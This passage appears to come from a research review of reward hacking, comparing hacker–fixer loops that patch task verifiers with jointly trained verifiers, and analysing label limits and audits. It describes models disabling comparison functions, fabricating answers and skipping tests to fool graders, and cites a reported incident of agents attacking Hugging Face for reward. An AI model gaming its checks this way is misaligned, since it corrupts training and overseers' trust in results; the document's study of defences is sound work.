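For the main test, Zeng and colleagues selected 102 Terminal Bench tasks. GPT-5.6-Luna, a relatively weak model, did the hacking and fixing. Three stronger models, GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then attacked the results. Each made three attempts per task under each condition, and an attack counted only if GPT-5.6-Sol judged it a real hack.

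The table shows the share of Claude Opus 5's attempts that succeeded. In the third column, the attacker received descriptions of publicly known exploits. In the fourth, it could read the current verifier's code.

| Version of the tasks | Attacks without hints (%) | Attacks with known exploits (%) | Attacks with verifier code (%) | Legitimate attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9 | 95.4 | 99.3 | 93.1 |
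| Isolated grading only | 30.1 | 18.3 | 96.1 | 94.4 |
| One repair, validated | 24.5 | 15.4 | 83.3 | 93.8 |
| One repair, not validated | 18.6 | 8.8 | 72.5 | 83.0 |
| Full loop | 12.1 | 5.2 | 63.1 | 91.2 |

Isolation provided most of the protection against known exploits and more than half of that against attacks without hints. It barely affected an attacker who could read the code, because such an attacker can look for outputs that fool the checks themselves. The loop's repairs produced nearly all of the improvement against this attacker.

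The effect on legitimate work was small. The fall from 93.1% to 91.2% is a difference of six attempts out of 306, which could easily be due to chance. The other two models' legitimate success rates also changed by no more than about two points.

A weak model's repairs can make attacks harder for stronger models, but in these tests they often failed to stop an attacker that could see the code. GPT-5.6-Sol's success rate per attempt fell from 82.4% to 49.3%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 83.3% to 40.2%. With the code in view, Claude Opus 5 still succeeded at least once on 71.6% of the repaired tasks.

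The original success rates also overstate how exploitable such tasks usually are, because the researchers chose tasks that GPT-5.6-Luna could both solve and hack. The loop needs an exploit to fix and legitimate solutions that the repaired verifier should still accept.

### Repeated repair compared with one-off repair

Zeng and colleagues also tested a simpler method. For each isolated task, they collected up to 15 successful attacks in at most 45 tries, then had the fixer repair them all at once. When Claude Opus 5 was the attacker and could see the verifier's code, 83.3% of attacks still succeeded after a validated repair, compared with 63.1% after the full loop.

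Without validation, one repair reduced the figure to 72.5%, but legitimate success fell to 83.0%. The validated single repair is the fairer comparison because the full loop also validates its patches. Compared with it, repeated repair leads by about 20 points, but its legitimate success is 2.6 points lower.

The loop improved steadily with more rounds:

| Round | Attacks without hints (%) | Attacks with verifier code (%) | Legitimate attempts (%) |
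|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (isolated grading only) | 30.1 | 96.1 | 94.4 |
| 2 | 18.3 | 76.8 | 92.8 |
| 5 | 13.1 | 72.9 | 91.8 |
| 10 | 12.7 | 67.0 | 91.5 |
| 15 | 12.1 | 63.1 | 91.2 |

After two rounds, the loop already outperformed the single validated repair. Later rounds helped mostly against an attacker who could read the code, since attacks without hints hardly declined after round five.

A task that asked the agent to correct a calculation in an astronomy library shows why searching for new hacks after each repair can help. The hacker first disabled a function that the verifier used to compare results. The fixer replaced the function, and the hacker found a way to interfere with the replacement. Further rounds exposed fabricated answers and skipped tests, which the fixer also blocked. In the final test, Claude Opus 5 failed in all three of its attacks on the resulting verifier, but succeeded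 in all three against the version with one repair, which still relied on the original comparison function.

The comparison does not fully isolate the benefit of searching again for attacks. The full loop cost about $153 in recorded model use, while the one-off method cost about $25. The loop could also repair each task many times, so some of its advantage may come from the extra repairs. A closer control would give the one-off method the same budget and several rounds of repair, but no new attacks between rounds.

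### Protecting legitimate solutions

A low attack success rate means little by itself, because a verifier that rejected everything would stop every attack. When Zeng and colleagues removed all three validation checks, attacks with access to the verifier's code succeeded 57.5% of the time, compared with 63.1% in the full loop, but the legitimate success rate fell to 71.2%.

Of the three checks, replaying known solutions seems to matter most for legitimate work. Without it, legitimate success was 87.6%. Removing either the reviewer or the fresh solver did not lower the rate, perhaps because the remaining checks caught most of the same mistakes. The fresh solver still helped in individual cases. For an image-classification task, one patch accepted all 11 known solutions, but its list of outputs lacked a file that a new legitimate solution needed. The solver's failure revealed the problem, and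 the fixer added the file.

The June experiments show what can happen with weaker validation. For KernelBench, a benchmark in which agents write faster programs for graphics processors, Zhong and colleagues checked each patch with only a reference solution. Their final verifier stopped every test attack by agents that could not see its code, but it also rejected every legitimate solution in the test. The patches had blocked a standard way of loading custom code, and the check missed this because the reference solution never used that method. One further repair, guided by a rejected solution, restored acceptance to 98% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 92% for Claude Opus 4.7, and the verifier still stopped the attacks.

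The June loop did use a model as the solver on 77 Terminal Bench tasks. On these tasks, attacks without hints fell from 39.2% to 16.7%, but legitimate success also fell, from 76.1% to 65.2%. Legitimate success fell much less in October, which suggests that the added checks helped, although the tasks and models also changed.

Legitimate success rates fell more in October on SETA, a collection of automatically generated command-line tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 92.5% to 84.5%, and Claude Opus 5's from 95.3% to 90.3%. This matters for training because developers who need thousands of tasks are likely to generate them automatically, and each wrongly rejected solution would push the generator away from correct work.

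Patching the verifier cannot fix every weakness. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a task that requires securely deleting a file. In the test environment, secure and ordinary deletion leave the same visible result, so a verifier that checks only the result cannot tell them apart. A monitor like the Qwen team's could help because it reads the commands that the agent ran.

### Whether anyone trained on the repaired tasks

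Neither hacker–fixer paper tested whether training a generator on repaired tasks reduces reward hacking or improves its work. Zeng and colleagues leave this to future research. We can't infer it from the attack results, partly because the attackers were told to cheat, and a generator in training normally would not be. But the generator would also get many more attempts than the attackers' three.

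After the full loop, Claude Opus 5 without hints still hacked 18 of the 102 tasks at least once, and it succeeded in 37 of its 54 attempts at those tasks. A generator that discovered one of these exploits could therefore earn the reward quite reliably. Repair had made most of the tasks much safer, but reinforcement learning on the full set could still teach the generator to hack.

Zhong and colleagues suggest that the loop would suit reinforcement learning if the hacker and the generator were the same kind of model, because they would probably find similar exploits. The hacker might still need updating as the generator learns. Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Repairing a Terminal Bench task cost about $1.45 in recorded model use in October, and a SETA task about $1.65, though these figures exclude some of the checks.

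A useful experiment would train copies of one generator on the original tasks, on tasks repaired once before training, and on tasks that the loop kept repairing as the generator improved. People or independent models would check whether the solutions really completed the tasks. Comparing the first two copies would show whether a better fixed verifier helps. The third copy would test the Qwen team's stronger claim that the verifier has to keep changing.

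## What the methods share, what they assume and where they differ

Each of these systems needs a source of labels for whether an output is right, even if the verifier is also learning. The table lists each system's label source, what changes during training, and how the researchers tested the result.

| System | What changes | Label source | What the verifier's training rewards | Frozen-verifier control | Measure of hacking |
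|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tango | Generator and verifier | Answer key | Final verdicts that match the key, and correct format | Last-letter task only | None |
| ANCORA | One model that writes and solves problems | Verus compiler | Nothing, because Verus never changes | Does not apply | None |
| PRIME | Generator and scoring model | Answer key and tests | Predicting whether an answer passed | Yes | Scoring model's accuracy only |
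| Cooper | Generator and scoring model | Rule checker's acceptances | Scoring a right answer above an altered copy | Yes | Training reward against test accuracy |
| Prover–verifier games | Generator and verifier | Answer key | Scoring right solutions above wrong ones | No | Attacks by new generators |
| RLAC | Generator and critic | External validator | Naming a requirement that the output fails | Yes | None |
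| CURE | One model that writes programs and tests | Existing unit tests | Tests that separate right programs from wrong ones | Partial: only the coder learned | None |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Generator and verifier | Experts, then repeated machine checks | Scores that match the label, and real faults | No | No rate, but experts graded final proofs |
| CoVerRL | One model in both roles | Majority vote | Verdicts that match the vote | Yes | Share of rewards that were correct |
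| Qwen team's monitor | Generator and a list of rules | Reviewing agent | Nothing, because the agent adds rules directly | No | Rate according to the same monitor |
| Hacker–fixer loops | Grading code | Judge model and known solutions | Nothing, because a fixer patches the code | Does not apply | Success rate of attacks |

Four of the eleven systems have a full frozen-verifier control, and Tango's control covers only a small artificial task. Cooper's control is the most informative about reward hacking, because reward rose while accuracy fell with the verifier frozen.

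*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 verifiers for robots and reports that researchers validate a verifier by comparing it with human labels, testing the policy it trains, or checking how it behaves under reward hacking. Most of the papers in the table rely mainly on the generator's benchmark scores, which can improve for reasons unrelated to hacking, such as extra feedback on individual steps.

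### The limit set by labels

Suppose a verifier earns 1 when its verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. For one kind of output, let ℓ be the chance that the label source accepts it and *v* the chance that the verifier does. The verifier's average reward is

```
v × ℓ + (1 − v) × (1 − ℓ)  =  (1 − ℓ) + v × (2ℓ − 1)
```

If ℓ is above one half, the reward rises with *v*, so the verifier does best by always accepting, and if ℓ is below one half, it does best by always rejecting. The formula does not include whether the output is right. If an exploit fools the label source 80% of the time, a verifier that accepts it gets an average reward of 0.8, while one that recognises and rejects it gets 0.2.

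Scoring models have a milder version of the same limit. PRIME's loss is lowest when the predicted probability of correctness equals ℓ, so the exploit would get a score of 0.8.

A verifier can still become more accurate than its labels. If a fifth of all labels are wrong at random, ℓ is 0.8 for right answers and 0.2 for wrong ones, and the best verifier makes no mistakes. Label errors are dangerous when they depend on something the generator can learn to produce. A real verifier may also reject an exploit because of what it learned from other examples, but further training on the bad labels pushes it towards accepting the exploit.

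The same problem underlies the proofs by Moya and colleagues about what can be learned from a fixed verifier's records. If two definitions of correctness produce identical labels, a verifier trained on those labels cannot learn which definition the developer meant.

How much this matters for an answer key depends on whether the developer wants only a correct final answer or sound reasoning as well. A good key rarely accepts a wrong final answer, but ℓ is still 1 when flawed reasoning reaches the right one. Tango's verifier could reject the faulty step and still accept the solution without losing reward, but its reward doesn't encourage this.

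A compiler has the same problem when the specification is too weak. The guarantee that Wilf and colleagues rely on covers only the specification as written, so in the earlier list-search example, Verus accepts a program that never searches the list. A language model trained on Verus's results would learn to accept that program too. Running Verus again would not help because it would give the same result.

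When a method uses a validator, the limit can also lead to false accusations. Suppose RLAC's critic can report either a real fault or a false one. The validator confirms the real fault only 10% of the time, because its reference source lacks the relevant fact, and wrongly confirms the false one 30% of the time. The false accusation then earns three times as much reward on average, so the critic learns to make it.

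A majority vote is less stable than these sources because the generator itself supplies the labels. Suppose a question draws only two answers, one right and one wrong, and the label is set by a vote of seven samples. If the generator gives the wrong answer 45% of the time, that answer wins the vote 39% of the time, so the verifier that best fits the labels rejects it. At 55%, the wrong answer wins 61% of the time, and the verifier that best fits the labels accepts it. A small change in the generator's error rate therefore reverses what the verifier is trained to accept, even though the right answer is the same.

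### Seeing and recognising the exploit

Accurate labels help only if the exploit appears in the verifier's training data, and the exploit may appear in the generator's training data much sooner. With a batch size of 256 questions, *RL Tango* uses 3,840 solutions to update the generator in each training cycle but only 256 to update the verifier. If one solution in a thousand contains an exploit, the generator's data includes at least one example in 98% of cycles, but the verifier's data does in only 23%.

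Some results support the need for fresh examples. Tango's verifier soon stopped improving when the researchers froze the generator, and PRIME's scoring model worked better without extra training on other models' answers. But Cooper's generator did not collapse, even though the method's altered answers do not resemble the gibberish that has fooled other verifiers. A verifier may therefore need examples that teach the right distinction, even if they do not contain the exploit itself.

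The verifier must also be able to distinguish exploits from right answers. Suppose it can't distinguish 60 right answers from 40 exploits, and the label source accepts 95% of the right answers and 10% of the exploits. For the whole group, ℓ is (57 + 4) / 100, or 0.61, so the best verifier accepts all 100, even though the labels are mostly accurate. If the exploits grow to 60 of the 100, ℓ falls to 0.44, and the best verifier rejects everything, including the 40 right answers.

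More capacity can help a verifier make finer distinctions, and *RL Tango* argues that if either the generator or the verifier is much weaker than the other, it can limit both. But the two need not be equally capable, because Tango's verifier started out weaker at mathematics than the generator and still helped it. In other cases, such as the earlier secure-deletion task, the verifier lacks the information it needs, so no amount of training would help.

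### Keeping pace and making different mistakes

An exploit can also spread before the verifier learns to detect it. Suppose each generator update multiplies the odds of an exploit by 1.1. An exploit that starts in 1% of outputs reaches half of them after about 48 updates and 99% after about 97. A verifier trained after every third generator update is trained 16 times before the exploit reaches half. Someone who revises a monitor every 100 updates makes the first revision after the exploit has passed 99%, when the generator may rarely produce honest attempts for training to reinforce.

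Cooper, which can update its scoring model at every step, avoided the collapse that occurred with a frozen one. Another solution is to restart the generator every round, as Kirchner and colleagues do, so that an exploit that dominates one round provides training data for the next verifier but does not carry over to the next generator. Frequent updates also do not guarantee that training settles, because the generator and verifier can keep adapting to each other in cycles. Researchers could measure the effect of update frequency by varying only the interval between verifier updates while keeping the total number of updates the same.

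If the generator and verifier share an error, updating them faster does not remove it. DeepSeekMath-V2 and CoVerRL are particularly exposed to this problem because their later labels come from the models being trained. Kong and colleagues found that repeated checks of a proof mostly give the same verdict, which suggests that the problem is common. Wan and colleagues describe comparable robot verifiers that rely on signals from the policy, such as its uncertainty. These signals are very easy to obtain, but they describe the model and relate only indirectly to success at the task. A majority vote similarly measures how consistent the generator is.

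Shared parameters alone do not cause this problem. ANCORA uses the same parameters to write problems and solve them, but Verus checks the programs independently. CoVerRL has no outside checker, so a shared mistake can affect the answer, the label and the verdict.

### Alternatives to training the verifier

A stronger fixed verifier avoids several of these assumptions. It needs no new labels during training, it cannot become more lenient, and an audit of it still applies a week later. Hacking is still possible, since Skalse and colleagues found that simplifying a reward usually fails to make it unhackable. But the verifier only has to withstand the generator that a developer trains, and some experiments suggest that a strong fixed verifier can nearly do so.

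The main difficulty is getting a good verifier. Wan and colleagues compare verifiers by availability (how cheap, early and frequent their verdicts are) and credibility (how much a high score reveals about performance on the task). They find that credibility falls as availability rises. Their survey covers robots, for which real tests are slow and expensive, but the systems in this report show a similar trade-off, with majority votes more available but less credible than expert graders.

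Developers often use scarce, credible labels to train an easy-to-run verifier as a substitute. According to Wan and colleagues, the harm from this substitution depends on how far the verifier's training data is from the outputs it later evaluates. This is perhaps the best general argument for training the generator and verifier together, because updating the verifier on the generator's latest outputs keeps that distance small. The argument is weaker when an easy-to-run verifier is already credible, as with math problems that have short numerical answers.

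One-off repair suits tasks where an attacker can find most of the weaknesses before training. A developer can test the repairs against known solutions and then leave the verifier unchanged, which makes results easier to reproduce. However, a repair can introduce a new weakness or miss an exploit that requires skills the generator has not yet learned. In the hacker–fixer experiments, repeated attacks and repairs protected the tasks better than a single repair but required more resources.

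Occasional audits by a better judge can work with any of these methods. Moya and colleagues derive a limit on hacking when audits steer the generator's updates. If *q*(*t*) is the share of accepted answers that are hacks at time *t*, then

```
q(t)  ≤  e^(−ct) × q(0)  +  (D / 4c) × (1 − e^(−ct))
```

*D* is the strongest pressure towards hacks from ordinary training, and *c* is the strength of the correction. The 4 appears because the pressure is proportional to *q*(1 − *q*), which is at most 1/4. If *D* is 0.2, *c* is 0.5 and half of the accepted answers are initially hacks, the limit falls from 50% to about 10% and stays there. Doubling *c* lowers the final limit to 5%.

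The guarantee requires accurate audits that cover every hack the generator produces. Moya and colleagues' small language-model experiment worked with partial coverage, but its hack was simple and the researchers had planted it.

Audits can reveal reward hacking even if they do not affect training. If 1% of accepted outputs are hacks, auditing 300 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. For a hack that makes up 0.1% of accepted outputs, reaching the same chance takes about 3,000 audits, so monitors that need little compute are useful for deciding which outputs to audit. Some audits should still be random, because a monitor would not select hacks it cannot recognise.

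### When the verifier is exact but training collapses

ANCORA shows that something other than the verifier can limit progress. One run collapsed after step 500, and its score on MBPP eventually fell to zero, although Verus applied the same exact check throughout. Yang does not attribute the collapse to any single component because this run differed from the main one in several settings. The control without proposer updates is clearer evidence, because it used the same verifier as the full system and still fell well behind it.

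Yang also points to Kimina-Prover, a 72-billion-parameter model that proves theorems in the formal language Lean. Its developers reported that its output format collapsed early in training, so they randomly discarded some samples with negative advantages. An exact checker can reject every invalid output, but it doesn't generate valid ones for the model to learn from.

ANCORA's main run did not collapse, but by the end the model had mixed results on few of the MBPP tasks Yang tested. In 100 attempts at each of 74 tasks, it never solved 40, always solved 30 and sometimes solved only four. GRPO learns by comparing better and worse attempts at the same task, so the other 70 tasks would have given it little or no signal, however accurate the verifier was. The problems the model wrote for itself had also become less varied. The proposer's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its outputs are,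 fell from 1.44 to 0.23 by step 2,245, although Yang does not claim that this caused the plateau.

A more informative reward might have helped, but partial credit has risks. In Yang's exploratory runs, rewarding surface features such as complete code blocks and loop annotations repeatedly worsened final performance. Ma and colleagues had much more success giving partial credit for facts that a formal verifier had proved. This may be because proving such facts is progress towards a full proof, whereas a model can add a loop annotation without proving anything. This explanation is tentative because Yang's runs were not a controlled comparison.

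ANCORA's rule for new problems decides which ones earn a reward, so someone who believes that the verifier is always the constraint could argue, with some reason, that the rule is also a verifier, and a poor one. But if "verifier" covers everything that affects a reward, it is hard to imagine a result that would count against the claim.

### Reward hacking as a problem of institutional design

A proposal from August 2026 treats reward hacking as a problem of institutional design. Its premise is that a generator that hacks is doing what it was trained to do, because the reward itself is wrong. Patching exploits by hand will eventually fail as generators become more capable. Training an adversarial verifier helps the defence keep up, but the verifier has only a limited supply of labels showing what people want, while the generator can get unlimited feedback from the verifier.

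The proposed solution resembles a legal system:

- The generator can appeal if a task is impossible or the verifier is broken, and it must attach evidence that another model can check.
- The verifier searches for hacks and keeps an archive of earlier ones.
- After each task, the generator gets a separate reward for accurately reporting any hacks it used.
- A second verifier with more computing power settles disagreements, and people decide the hardest cases.
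- Random audits cover cases in which everyone agrees.

The main example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the proposal, the agents' task was impossible because the files they needed were missing. The verifier could not detect this and the agents had no way to report it, so they could only get a reward by hacking. An appeal would have given them a legitimate alternative and alerted the developers to the missing files.

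To discourage false appeals, the system has the generator output the probability that its appeal will succeed, then subtracts the squared error from its reward. If the true chance is 30%, the average penalty is 0.21 for an output of 0.3 and 0.57 for an output of 0.9, so the generator does best by giving its honest estimate. But this penalty does not stop pointless appeals, because a generator can file a hopeless one, output a probability near zero and lose almost nothing. The system would need a separate penalty for wasting the judge's time.

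A more basic reply is that a hierarchy of judges only moves the label limit to the highest judge. The probability scores train each model to predict the next judge's decision. If the highest judge usually accepts an exploit, a well-calibrated generator learns to give a report of it a low probability of success. The proposal concedes that every judge can be wrong and that all of them can share a mistake. Courts partly guard against shared mistakes by hearing people with different knowledge and interests, but several language models may have learned from much the same data.

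This reply does not defeat the whole proposal, because parts of the proposal add new information. For example, an appeal about a missing file gives the judge a fact to check, which is the kind of outside evidence that Moya and colleagues' proofs require. Appeals are also easy to test separately. Researchers could plant impossible tasks in two otherwise identical training runs, let the generator report them in only one of the runs, and have people compare how often each generator hacks.
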